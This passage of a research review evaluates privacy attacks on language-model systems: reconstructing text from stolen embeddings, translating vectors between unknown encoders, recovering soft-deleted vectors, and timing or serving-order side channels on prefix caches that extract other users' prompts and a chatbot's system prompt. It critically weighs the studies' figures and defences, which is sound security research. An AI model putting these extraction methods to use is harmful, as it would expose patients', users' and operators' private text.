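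GTR's rates of 6.0% to 14.8% are far below the original 92%, but this was a much weaker attack. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds of correction instead of 50 and left out the search across several guesses. In the original experiment, leaving out only the search lowered the rate to about 41%. The training data also matched the test data less closely. The original model was trained and tested on Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. The new one was trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on single sentences or snippets from other sources, probably 12 to 20 tokens long. The replication had already shown how much such a mismatch can lower the rate. The looser matching rule can't explain the lower rates, because it can only raise them.

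For the same reasons, 47.4% is probably well below what a stronger attack would achieve on text-embedding-3-small. The result still shows that a current commercial encoder is vulnerable to a 2023 method. The ranking of the three encoders is less certain because it rests on one attack method and one training run per encoder.

Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they had no baseline, such as a run with shuffled embeddings. This matters little for exact matches, because an attacker without the embedding would rarely guess the exact sentence. It matters more for BERTScore, which measures similarity by using another language model to compare words in context. Every kind of prose scored above 87 out of 100, including the Wikipedia passages from GTR, of which only 9.0% were exact. Without knowing what an unrelated English sentence would score, one can't tell how much of that came from the embedding.

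### Methods that need fewer examples

Vec2Text requires two newly trained models and millions of encoder queries for each encoder. Later methods reduce the training, the queries or both.

ALGEN, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains a decoder only once, on embeddings from the attacker's own encoder. They used 150,000 public texts for this. To attack a different encoder, they need a few leaked texts together with that encoder's vectors. They embed the same texts with their own encoder and look for the matrix W that best converts one set of vectors into the other, minimising

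Σ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²,

where vᵢ is the leaked vector of text i and aᵢ the attacker's own vector for it. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with a direct solution, so it needs no further training. Multiplying a stolen vector by W then turns it into one that the decoder can use.

The measure of success was Rouge-L, a score out of 100 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on the encoders tested, and about 41 on two from OpenAI. Random vectors scored 7. The decoder scored only 54 on embeddings from its own encoder, so a better matrix could not have raised the results much.

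Chen and colleagues also describe an attack with a single leaked pair as partly successful, with a Rouge-L of about 10. This seems too generous, because random vectors score 7. With one pair, the least-squares solution also turns every stolen vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the decoder receives almost the same input whatever the text was. Thirty pairs brought the score above 20, which is better evidence that the method works with few examples.

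ALGEN's performance depends on the text its decoder was trained on. On MS MARCO passages embedded with ada-002, it scored 24 with a decoder trained on similar passages and 19 with one trained on other web text. It also recovers few names, dates, numbers and similar specifics, with F1 scores between 20 and 24. Word-overlap scores can understate leakage across languages. An attack with an English-trained decoder often reconstructed French texts in English. Such output scores low but is still useful to an attacker who reads English.

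*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSInvert, a method that needs no leaked pairs and no training on the target encoder. It uses a language model to build up a text token by token. At each step, the attacker extends each of 30 partial texts with 30 likely next tokens from the model, embeds the 900 results and keeps the 30 closest to the stolen vector. In the first search, the attacker prompts the model for a story, and in later searches for a sentence similar to the best result so far. A correction model, trained once on reconstructions from another encoder, then predicts the original wording from these attempts.

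On 32-token MS MARCO passages, ZSInvert's token F1 was between 50 and 60 for four encoders. The 2020 bag-of-words method scored about the same on Wikipedia passages, but ZSInvert produces readable sentences. In one example, the original passage gave the cost of removing a 45-foot tree as around $450. The reconstruction kept both numbers and changed most of the wording.

Zhang and colleagues also reconstructed the first 32 tokens of emails from the energy company Enron. They asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original, and it answered yes for 82% to 92% of them, depending on the encoder. This test is very easy to pass, because a garbled message of congratulations would count as a leak if the original also offered congratulations. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often an unrelated email would pass. The encoder whose reconstructions had the lowest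 word overlap with the originals, a token F1 of 22, had the highest leakage rate.

The ZSInvert paper describes its method as needing far fewer queries than Vec2Text, but this depends on how many vectors the attacker has. With the paper's settings, one search over 32 tokens embeds about 28,000 partial texts, so the nine rounds used for MS MARCO take about 250,000 queries per vector. Vec2Text needs millions of queries once and then at most 3,200 per vector, so it takes fewer in total if the attacker has more than a few dozen vectors. For an open encoder that runs on the attacker's own computer, the difference only affects computing time, but a commercial provider charges for every query and could notice the queries.

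Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, reduce the number of queries by estimating most of the embeddings. Their method also has a language model propose the next token, but the attacker first embeds the candidates with a local encoder. A matrix W predicts what the target encoder would return for each, and only the most promising candidates go to the target encoder itself. The attacker uses its responses to update W by ridge regression, which minimises

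Σ ‖aᵢW − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖².

Here aᵢ is the local vector of candidate i and vᵢ is the target encoder's vector for it. The second term penalises large entries in W, which keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples. As the predictions improve, the method gives more weight to similarity to the stolen vector when choosing tokens. It sends 150 candidates for the first token, 40 for the second, and then a fifth fewer at each step than at the one before. For a 32-token text this is about 350 queries, or more if the quota applies separately to each of the ten partial texts the search keeps.

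On 200 MS MARCO texts, Zero2Text's Rouge-L ranged from 19 for GTR to 26 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. ALGEN scored 14 to 16 on the same texts, and Vec2Text 8 to 9. Zero2Text scored only slightly lower on biomedical papers, between 17 and 26.

That comparison puts Vec2Text at a great disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues gave it only 1,000 training pairs instead of 5 million, and those pairs came from a different kind of text. An attacker who can query the encoder for Zero2Text could usually embed public texts for Vec2Text too. Zero2Text makes more sense when the provider limits the number of queries, or when the attacker wants to read only a few vectors.

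The attack in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) makes no queries while it runs. A small model receives the embedding and a row of blanks, fills in all positions at once, and then refines them together, in eight passes. It can revise any position, whereas GEIA writes from left to right and cannot change earlier words. The model still needs training for each encoder, in this case on 2 million texts.

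Xiao reports 81.3% token accuracy in reconstructing 32-token texts from embeddings by the open encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and 75% to 79% for models trained on two other encoders. Even at 81.3%, few texts may be reconstructed perfectly. If errors were independent, only about one text in 750 would have all 32 tokens right. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from token accuracy alone.

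### Which scores can be compared

| Method | Needed in advance for each encoder | Queries per stolen vector | Texts tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | 5 million texts with embeddings | Up to 3,200 | 32 tokens, Wikipedia, GTR | 92% exact match |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 leaked pairs | None | Web text, several encoders | Rouge-L 38 to 46 |
| ZSInvert | Nothing | About 250,000 | 32 tokens, MS MARCO, four encoders | Token F1 50 to 60 |
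| Zero2Text | Nothing | About 350 or more | Up to 32 tokens, MS MARCO, four encoders | Rouge-L 19 to 26 |
| Masked diffusion | 2 million texts with embeddings | None | 32 tokens, web text, three encoders | 75% to 81% of tokens right |

The results in the last column can't be ranked against each other. Token F1 gives credit for a correct word anywhere in the text, token accuracy only for the correct word in the correct position, and exact match only for a perfect text. ALGEN's Rouge-L scores of 38–46 also can't be compared with Zero2Text's 19–26. On text-embedding-3-large, ALGEN scored 41 in the experiment by Chen and colleagues and 15 in the one by Kim and colleagues, which used different test texts and took its leaked pairs from a different collection.

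Token F1 on GTR embeddings of 32-token texts allows a rough comparison of Vec2Text and ZSInvert. Vec2Text scored 99 on Wikipedia passages, and ZSInvert scored 54 on MS MARCO passages. The collections differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Vec2Text, the oldest of the five methods, is still the best choice for an attacker able to do the preparation it requires, at least on short texts similar to its training data.

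### Longer texts and single facts

These experiments stop at 128 tokens, while OpenAI's current encoders accept 8,192 and a retrieval system may well store chunks of several hundred. With one encoder, ZSInvert's token F1 was 52 for texts of 16 tokens and 53 for texts of 128, but the cosine similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the original's fell from 0.81 to 0.73. A steady F1 can hide a loss of detail because two long texts share more common words by chance than two short ones do.

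Badger's low score on 512-token texts came from a single attempt with no way to check the guess. Vec2Text's first attempts were also poor, even on short texts. We don't know how much of a 500-token chunk repeated correction would recover.

There is also little evidence on the recovery of specific sensitive facts. The experiment on clinical notes measured the recovery of names, and Chen and colleagues scored names, dates and numbers, but most of the other scores give the word "the" as much weight as a diagnosis. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure the recovery of names, numbers or sensitive details.

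A real attacker may also have an easier task than reconstructing a whole text from its embedding. Someone who has the hospital's standard discharge letter and knows most of a patient's details could fill in each possible dose, embed the results and see which comes closest to the stolen vector, which takes eight queries if there are eight possible doses. This would work only if the attacker knew the rest of the letter almost exactly, because any other unknown detail also changes the vector, possibly by more than the dose does. Reconstruction scores don't measure how much the attacker needs to know.

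## Experiments on embeddings from an unknown encoder or a deleted record

Someone who copies the hospital's vectors may not know which encoder made them. Without that knowledge, they can't embed a guess to compare it with a stolen vector. The number of dimensions narrows the choice but often doesn't identify the encoder. Of the 13 open encoders that Raelijohn and colleagues tested, only one produces vectors with 2,560 dimensions, but six produce vectors with 768. If the hospital had trained its own encoder, an outsider probably couldn't query it.

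### Translating vectors without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translate the stolen vectors into the format of an encoder that the attacker has. Their method, vec2vec, needs a large set of stolen vectors and a large set that the attacker makes from other texts with the known encoder. It doesn't require queries to the unknown encoder or any leaked texts.

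A translation passes through three small networks. An input adapter A₁ converts the stolen vector x into a shared space, a common network T processes it there, and an output adapter B₂ converts the result into the known encoder's format:

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))).

A second translator, F₂, translates in the opposite direction through the same T. Since there are no correct translations to learn from, training relies on indirect conditions, mainly an adversarial one. A discriminator network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Similar adversarial training in the shared space makes vectors from the two encoders indistinguishable there too.

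This only makes the translated vectors look right as a group. The translator could still turn every cardiology letter into a plausible vector for an orthopaedic one. Cycle consistency therefore requires that a vector translated there and back return to where it started, which means minimising

‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².

A consistent swap of cardiology and orthopaedics could also pass that test. The last condition makes such a swap harder by requiring pairs of vectors to be about as similar after translation as before, so a swapped topic would have the wrong neighbours. For one pair of encoders, leaving out any one of the cycle condition, the similarity condition or the contest in the shared space cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero.

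Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million 64-token texts per encoder from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. The two encoders had no training texts in common. To test a translator, they embedded new texts with both encoders, translated one encoder's vectors, and checked whether the other encoder's vector closest to each translation came from the same text. They compared each translation with 8,192 candidates, so guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time. For tweets, they used 800 candidates.

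The results depend heavily on whether the two encoders share a backbone, the pretrained language model that an encoder's developers start from. Three of the five main encoders build on BERT, a 2018 model from Google. The table gives the range across encoder pairs, with the untranslated vectors as the baseline.

| Test | Different backbones: translated | Different backbones: untranslated | Same backbone: translated | Same backbone: untranslated |
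|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, correct match | 82–100% | 0% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets, correct match | 53–100% | 0% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Clinical records, correct match | 1–60% | 0% | 46–100% | 59–100% |
| Clinical records, a correct disease in ten guesses | 9–36% | 3–20% | 36–90% | 40–98% |

Vec2vec works almost perfectly on text like its training data, even between encoders with different backbones. On clinical records, its matching rate ranges from 1% to 100%, but the 100% comes from two encoders whose vectors match perfectly without translation. The best rate across different backbones was 60%. Translating the vectors made the matches worse for four of the six same-backbone combinations.

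These failures do not show up in average cosine similarity. Translations of clinical records from GTR to the E5 encoder had an average cosine of 0.82 with the true E5 vectors, but the nearest true vector was the right one for only 1% of them. A baseline that averaged E5 vectors reached 0.93 and matched almost none.

### What the translated vectors reveal

A correct match shows that a translation is accurate, but a thief has no true vectors to match against, so Jha and colleagues tried to extract information from the translations directly. They compared each translated clinical record with the embeddings of 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if any of the ten closest applied to the patient. Between encoders with different backbones, this worked for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation, and translation helped in 12 of 14 combinations. With vectors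 from the known encoder, the rate would have been 76% to 100%. The translations therefore carry some medical information but lose most of what vectors from that encoder would have revealed. Between encoders with the same backbone, the untranslated vectors did better every time.

They also ran ZSInvert on translated vectors of 50 Enron emails and had GPT-4o apply the same lenient leakage test as in the ZSInvert experiments. For the best pairs of encoders, 80% of the emails counted as leaked. With only 50 emails, the true rate for such a pair could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, and selecting the best pairs biases the figure upward. This experiment also has no rate for unrelated emails. One reconstruction turned a notice that an expense report was ready for approval into a phrase about an upcoming expense statement. That reveals the email's topic, which is much less than Vec2Text recovers from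 a short text when the encoder is known.

An attacker would need a fairly large database of stolen vectors. In a test on one pair of encoders, translations matched correctly 92% of the time with 500,000 vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. The test always used a million vectors from the known encoder, which is a fair assumption because an attacker can generate as many of those as needed.

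The training data are less realistic, because both sets of texts always came from the same collection, so the overall shapes of the two sets of vectors differed only because of the encoders. A thief with the hospital's database has vectors of discharge letters and would have to find public texts that resemble them. The test on clinical records doesn't cover this case, because the translator had already learned from a million Natural Questions vectors made by the supposedly unknown encoder. An attacker with only clinical vectors might do better, because the translator would train on the right kind of text, or worse, because the public texts would differ from the hospital's.

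Training is also unreliable. With related encoders, 14 of 15 runs reached a matching rate of 80% within the time allowed, but with unrelated encoders only 3 of 15 did. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A thief couldn't measure the matching rate and would have to choose a run by some other sign, such as the training losses. A full run took one to seven days on a GPU.

### Faster translation, and linking known documents

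Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, removed most of that cost by replacing the adversarial training with a single matrix. The method sorts each set of vectors into 20 clusters and looks for the matching π between the two sets of clusters that maximises

Σᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ S′π(i)π(j),

where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the centres of clusters i and j in one set and S′ gives the similarities in the other. If letters about hearts, births and invoices form three clusters, the method looks for three clusters in the other set with the same pattern of similarities. After repeating this 30 times to average out bad matchings, it describes every vector by its similarity to the matched centres. It then pairs each vector with the average of its 50 closest counterparts and computes the rotation that best fits the pairs. Repeated matching and refitting improve the result.

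One run of Dar's method takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Dar got 96% to 100% correct matches on Natural Questions, using the same five encoders and about 26,000 vectors from each. Repeated runs gave almost identical results, except that one pair of encoders needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and its accuracy still occasionally fell to about 90%. The computing demands and instability of vec2vec therefore no longer offer much protection. But Dar did not test clinical records or try to recover text, and both sets of vectors again came from the same collection.

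In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) match vectors that belong to the same document across two databases made by different encoders. They present this as a way to merge databases, but an attacker with a stolen database could also use it to find out which documents from a folder of suspected ones are in the database. After embedding the folder and linking the vectors, the attacker would have the complete text of every matched document without reconstructing it from its vector.

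The method starts from 15 to 30 known pairs, called anchors, and describes each vector by its distances to a sample of these anchors. It proposes links between vectors with similar descriptions, repeats this with many different samples, and keeps the links that come up often. These links become anchors for the next round. Without this step, the method found only about 2% of the links in one test.

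With 15 anchors and 30% of all documents present in both databases, the method found 80% to 96% of the shared documents, and 77% to 83% of its links were correct. The encoders included commercial ones from OpenAI and Mistral, which neither vec2vec nor mini-vec2vec had tested. On 5.4 million documents with 30 anchors, the method found 69% of the shared documents, and 94% of its links were correct. This run took under an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

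Linking becomes less accurate as the overlap shrinks. For one collection, the share of correct links fell from 84% to 63% when the overlap dropped from 30% to 15%, and an attacker checking a few suspected letters might have far less overlap. The attack also needs anchor texts embedded with both encoders. Chen, Cao and colleagues show that texts from an unrelated public collection work as anchors, but an attacker who can't query the unknown encoder would need some leaked pairs, or a way to insert documents into the database and recognise their vectors.

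### Is there a universal geometry?

Jha and colleagues explain their results with a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world. The strong form adds that one can learn to translate between models' representations without paired examples. If this were true for all text encoders, keeping the encoder secret would offer little protection.

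The evidence for convergence has since weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise because networks get deeper or wider. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with its value on shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different models still placed the same items close together, even across different kinds of data such as images and text, but the distances between those items did not match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the hypothesis is a claim of very strong agreement, while its evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which is among the weakest forms of agreement.

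Chen, Cao and colleagues found more agreement than that at short range. Between the Mistral and OpenAI encoders, distances between similar texts had a correlation above 0.8 in one collection, while the correlation for dissimilar texts was close to zero. They also prove that, for two encoders that are optimal near a text x under a simplified training objective,

‖f₁(x) − f₁(y)‖ ≈ κ ‖f₂(x) − f₂(y)‖

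for any text y close enough to x, where κ is a constant. This concerns encoders trained to place similar texts together and unrelated ones apart. Gröger and colleagues compared a wider range of models, which may be why they found less agreement on distances.

These results are consistent with the successful translations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after correction, the overall measures no longer show a trend with model size. An attacker doesn't need that trend, only enough similarity between two particular encoders, which Dar's rotations show for five small text encoders. With CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, vec2vec's matching rate ranged from 0% to 72%, so "universal" is too strong a word for what the experiments found.

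### Identifying the encoder from retrieved documents

An attacker who can identify the encoder doesn't need to translate its vectors. The embedding inference attack by Raelijohn and colleagues identifies the encoder in systems that search a public document collection and show users the retrieved documents. The attacker never sees a vector during the attack, but aims to prepare for inverting other users' questions if the vectors for those questions leak later.

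The attacker downloads the same documents, embeds them with every candidate encoder and works out which ones each would return for a given question. The Jaccard index compares these with the real results:

J = |S ∩ C| / |S ∪ C|,

where S is the set of documents the system returned and C the set the candidate would return. If each contains three documents and they share two, J is 2/4, or 0.5. If the attacker has copied the rest of the system correctly, the right encoder gives J = 1 for every question, so a lower value rules a candidate out.

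Raelijohn and colleagues used 7,400 MS MARCO documents and had a language model write 7,433 questions about them. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of the questions (17%) could each rule out all the wrong candidate encoders. With five documents, 4,547 (61%) could. Even with three documents, someone asking random questions would need about six on average to find one that rules out all the wrong encoders, and questions that rule out only some of them shorten the search. All 33 of the meaningless strings, bare instructions and questions about the system itself that the team tried also worked. In AnythingLLM, an open-source RAG application, the language model generally refused to answer the meaningless strings, but the system still retrieved documents for them. That test had only three candidate encoders.

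The effect of a reranker is less clear than the paper suggests. When the target system reranked 25 documents and returned the best three, the number of decisive questions rose to 1,860. A question counts as decisive if the system's results differ from those of every wrong encoder. But a reranker that the attacker hasn't copied makes the results differ from the right encoder's too, so an attacker who required J = 1 could rule out the right encoder as well. The experiment compared each system only with the other encoders, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen.

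A similarity threshold, which drops documents that score too low against the question, reduced the number of decisive questions more convincingly:

| Minimum cosine similarity | Decisive questions, three documents | Decisive questions, five documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,249 | 4,547 |
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 4,545 |
| 0.50 | 580 | 2,244 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 721 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 35 |

At 0.50, all 33 unusual inputs stopped working. But eight remaining questions may still be enough, because an attacker who has the documents and the candidate encoders can search offline for decisive questions before asking any.

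How much the threshold harms retrieval depends on the encoder. With LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, a threshold of 0.50 cut the share of relevant documents among the first 1,000 results from 54% to 15%. With e5-large-v2, that share stayed at 98% even at a threshold of 0.75, but only because an average of 999 of 1,000 documents passed, so the threshold probably hides little about that encoder. Raelijohn and colleagues also suggest hiding the retrieved documents or mixing in random ones. Hiding them prevents users from checking the sources, and random documents may make the answers worse.

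The hospital is fairly safe from this attack because an outsider doesn't have its letters to embed. A homework helper or a medical search engine built on published articles is more exposed. The attacker must still divide the documents into chunks as the system does, and the experiments did not test a different division or commercial encoders.

### Vectors that remain after deletion

*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) shows that after a hospital's database confirms it has deleted a discharge letter at the patient's request, the letter's vector may still be on the disk. Many vector databases use an index called a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, which links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours. A search follows these links towards the question's vector. Removing a vector would break the routes that pass through it, and repairing them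 takes time, so databases often use soft deletion, which marks the record as deleted and leaves it out of the results.

The attacker here can read the raw files, for example as an insider or from a stolen backup. In ChromaDB, an open-source database, the researchers stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts and deleted 500. The database no longer returned the deleted records, but all 500 vectors were still in the index file, practically unchanged. FAISS, a search library, also kept every vector, but its HNSW index has no delete function, so this shows only that an application can't rely on the index to delete vectors. The researchers could not extract any vectors from Weaviate. They infer that the deleted vectors remain because the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, which is weak evidence. They did not test Pinecone or Qdrant, and they note that some systems clean up deleted vectors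 later.

They then ran Vec2Text on the recovered vectors, usually with the right encoder, GTR.

| Deleted records | Sample | What Vec2Text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies of living people | 98 | 25.5% of names, 46.4% of places, 6.2% of organisations |
| Computer-generated clinical records | 1,000 | 65.0% of first names, 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, 3.4% of drugs, no dates of birth |
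| Real intensive-care notes | 100 | Almost nothing (Rouge-L below 1 out of 100) |
| Texts embedded with an OpenAI encoder | Not given | Almost nothing (Rouge-L of 2) |

The surnames are good evidence of leakage, because 200 random vectors never produced a correct one. There is no such baseline for diagnoses. On the 500 ordinary Wikipedia texts, Rouge-L was 21. The researchers compare this with a score of zero for encrypted vectors, but the fairer baseline is the score of 7 for vectors they had destroyed with noise, since any fluent English shares some words with the original. The texts ran to 512 characters, roughly four times as long as the passages on which Vec2Text does best.

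On the real clinical notes, extra training on medical texts and a wider search raised the score to 23, but only on "retained records", a subset the paper doesn't define. Compressing the vectors to 8 bits per number barely protected the Wikipedia texts, and even at one bit per number the score was 12.

Chakraborttii and colleagues also conclude that an attacker does not need to know the encoder, but their test does not support this. They reconstructed texts from GTR vectors with the GTR version of Vec2Text, then used three other encoders to check that the results resembled the originals. This shows that the reconstructions kept some of the meaning, but the attack itself used the right encoder. When they ran it on OpenAI vectors, for which it had the wrong encoder, it scored 2. Translating the vectors first might improve that score, but they did not try it.

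Soft deletion also makes searches near the deleted vectors slightly slower, at 34.8 microseconds compared with 33.3 after real removal. An observer would need more than seven million measurements to distinguish soft deletion from real removal with 98% accuracy through a network with a millisecond of random delay.

The proposed remedy encrypts a user's vectors at deletion and destroys the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, and Vec2Text then recovered nothing. Overwriting the vectors with random numbers should protect the text just as well. Chakraborttii and colleagues count rebuilding the whole index as a failure because an attacker may already have copied the old file, but they acknowledge that their method can't protect earlier copies either. Encrypting the vectors from the start would protect backups too, provided the keys were stored elsewhere, but the database would then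 have to search encrypted vectors.

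## Laboratory experiments on response time

An attacker who shares a language-model server with other users can carry out a timing attack just by sending requests and measuring how long each answer takes to begin. Unlike an inversion attack, this doesn't require a stolen embedding.

### Why a cached opening answers sooner

With a cache hit, the model doesn't have to process the shared opening again. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate the cost of that processing for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Each token takes about 14 billion operations, and at 312 trillion operations per second this comes to

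(14 × 10⁹) / (312 × 10¹²) s ≈ 0.045 ms.

If the cache already holds the token's keys and values, the processor only has to load about half a megabyte from memory, which takes 0.00035 ms. A cache hit therefore saves almost all the work on a token, but that is only about 0.05 ms. A shared opening of 1,000 tokens saves about 45 ms, and with a 70-billion-parameter model the saving is roughly ten times as large.

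With each new guess, an attacker therefore learns whether someone else sharing the cache has sent a prompt with the same opening. At the hospital, the guess might be a request to summarise a named patient's discharge letter.

The same test works for a document that an application places in its prompts. The attacker must already have a copy, so a hit reveals only that someone on the system is working with it. Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm whose uploads could expose its part in a merger.

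They tested this with a summarising application they built on DeepSeek's commercial service. All users' requests went through one DeepSeek account, so the users shared a cache. The attacker had 200 documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens each, 100 of which the victim had uploaded. Any response that began within two seconds counted as a hit. The test was right 89% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5%. If the 89% is the true-positive rate, as the paper's definitions suggest, and only one in 100 candidate documents had been uploaded, about 15% of hits would be documents the victim had uploaded.

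### Guessing a prompt one token at a time

An attacker can recover an unknown prompt one token at a time because a prefix cache responds to partial matches. Once a hit confirms the first token, the attacker keeps it and guesses only the second, so finding n tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes at most n × V guesses. If the cache matched only whole prompts, it could take Vⁿ guesses. For 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, n × V is about a million and Vⁿ is about 10¹⁴⁴.

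This requires a cache that can match any number of tokens. SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, can share openings down to a single token. vLLM, another such program, stores them in blocks of 16 tokens, according to Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*. The attacker then has to guess a whole block before anything speeds up. With blocks of b tokens, the maximum becomes

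(n / b) × Vᵇ,

which for the same 32 tokens and blocks of 16 is about 10⁷².

Blocks offer much less protection when the attacker knows most of the text. If the only unknown is a dose with eight possible values, eight guesses are enough whatever the block size. If the drug is also unknown, with 20 possibilities, the attacker needs up to 160 guesses when drug and dose fall in the same block and up to 28 when they fall in different blocks. *InputSnatch*, an attack on vLLM's 16-token blocks, relies on knowing the prompt's fixed structure. Abu Bakar (2026) reports in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* that it extracted 62% of inputs exactly in a medical setting.

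An attacker can also weaken the protection by using a language model to propose likely continuations. Song and colleagues simulated a cache that shares prompt openings only in units of K tokens, using error rates from their real timing tests. Raising K from 1 to 4 cut the share of tokens recovered from 91.5% to 49.0%. The number of requests per token, including those made in failed attempts, rose only from 215 to 471, whereas an exhaustive search would have become trillions of times longer. The number rose so little because a language model often predicts the next four words of a stock phrase correctly, and because the attacker gave up on any position after 80 guesses.

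### Recovering a chatbot's instructions

In their main experiment, Song and colleagues attacked a chatbot's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which many companies treat as a trade secret. The chatbot ran on their own network, using SGLang and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The attacker could put the system prompt in the cache at any time by asking the chatbot a question, and could send raw text to the same server. Attacking the system prompt is easier than spying on another user, whose prompt may arrive only once and at an unknown time.

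Each measurement compared the response time for a guess with that for a text known to be absent from the cache. In a test with 4,000 hits and 4,000 misses, a single comparison had a true-positive rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 10%. A vote over ten comparisons improved these rates to 99% and 0.3%. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have cut the false-positive rate to about 0.015%, so some of the noise probably affected several measurements in the same way.

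The guesses came from a smaller Llama model that the researchers had trained on a public collection of over 350,000 computer-generated system prompts, after holding back 200 as targets. Each recovered token took an average of 5.6 guesses and 111 requests, or about 20 requests per guess. Ten of these were for the guess and ten for the comparison text, so the count seems to leave out the requests that cleared the cache between attempts.

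The paper reports a recovery accuracy of 89% for individual tokens. The attack cannot recover anything after a token it misses, so if each token has an 89% chance of recovery, the attack recovers an average of about eight tokens before its first failure. The recovered lengths fit this estimate. The attack recovered an average of 11.6 tokens from the 100 prompts where it did best, and Song and colleagues give no average for the other 100. The longest recovery was 81 tokens and took 10,260 requests.

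### Serving order as the signal

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of responses rather than measured response times. SGLang's default scheduler serves the waiting request with the longest cached opening first. PromptPeek sends its guesses among filler requests that match the cache to a known length. A correct guess matches one more token than the wrong ones, so its response arrives before theirs.

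Wu and colleagues tested the attack on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model running on one A100 GPU. The attacker was an ordinary user who knew how the scheduler worked and used a copy of the same model to generate guesses. The researchers varied what else the attacker knew.

| Prompts | Nothing else known | Template known, user's input secret | Input and answer known, template secret |
|---|---|---|---|
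| Marketplace prompts with blanks to fill in | 31% in full, 212 guesses per token | 94% in full, 132 per token | 54% in full, 59 per token |
| 153 prompts that assign the model a role | 78% in full, 126 per token | 99% in full, 68 per token | 98% in full, 21 per token |
| 1,000 prompts with an instruction | 90% in full, 172 per token | 99.7% in full, 50 per token | 99.5% in full, 18 per token |

The paper's own success rates are higher, at 95%, 99% and 98% for the three columns, because they include partial recoveries. For example, when the attacker knew nothing else, the attack fully recovered 56 of the 180 marketplace prompts and partly recovered another 102, and the paper counts all 158 as successes. Some partial recoveries would still do harm. The attack extracted the user's monthly income and a list of regular expenses from one long budgeting prompt before it got stuck.

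The attack is much more dangerous when the attacker knows the template. One marketplace template had fields for the user's sex, age, weight and height, and the attacker recovered all four in 60 guesses.

Wu and colleagues' count of 60 guesses excludes the filler requests that the attacker also had to send. The server processed up to 16 requests at a time, so the attacker could read the order only by sending more than 16 filler requests before the guesses and more than 16 after them. In these tests the attacker sent one guess at a time, so each guess needed more than 30 additional requests. An operator who limited or monitored requests would therefore have many more to notice than the table suggests.

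### What timing adds to a language model's guesses

A hit or a miss carries at most one bit. Song and colleagues needed 5.6 guesses per recovered token, so the timing supplied at most 5.6 bits per token. Identifying one token in the Llama model's vocabulary of about 128,000 would take about 17 bits if all tokens were equally likely. The language model made up the difference by ordering the guesses so that likely tokens came first.

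In the PromptPeek experiments, over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, and a few very difficult ones account for the high averages. In a question about the division of the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt and 24 with some background knowledge. Names and other unusual details are the hardest to guess, and they are often what a user most wants to keep private.

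Neither experiment reports how much of the prompts the language model could have written without timing data. Pennas and Guarnieri (2026) provide some evidence in *CacheSolidarity* (also titled *PrefixWall*), where they used BERT to find and hide the sensitive words in four collections of prompts and then to guess them. BERT recovered the hidden details in up to 52.5% of the prompts that contained secrets.

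That figure shows how often BERT could produce the right answer, and no one timed anything to obtain it. An attacker would match it only by using the cache to identify the right answer correctly every time. BERT's first guess was right for just 1.5% to 5.0% of prompts, depending on the collection. Without timing, an attacker would have to rely on that guess and could not tell whether it was right. Timing could therefore help an attacker a lot, but the experiment doesn't measure how much it would help on a real server.

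### Caches that match by meaning

A semantic cache stores complete answers and reuses them for questions with a similar meaning. It computes an embedding of each new question and, if this is close enough to the embedding of an earlier question, returns the earlier answer without running the language model. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so the difference is much easier to measure than with a prefix cache. An attacker also doesn't need the exact wording of the earlier question to get a hit.

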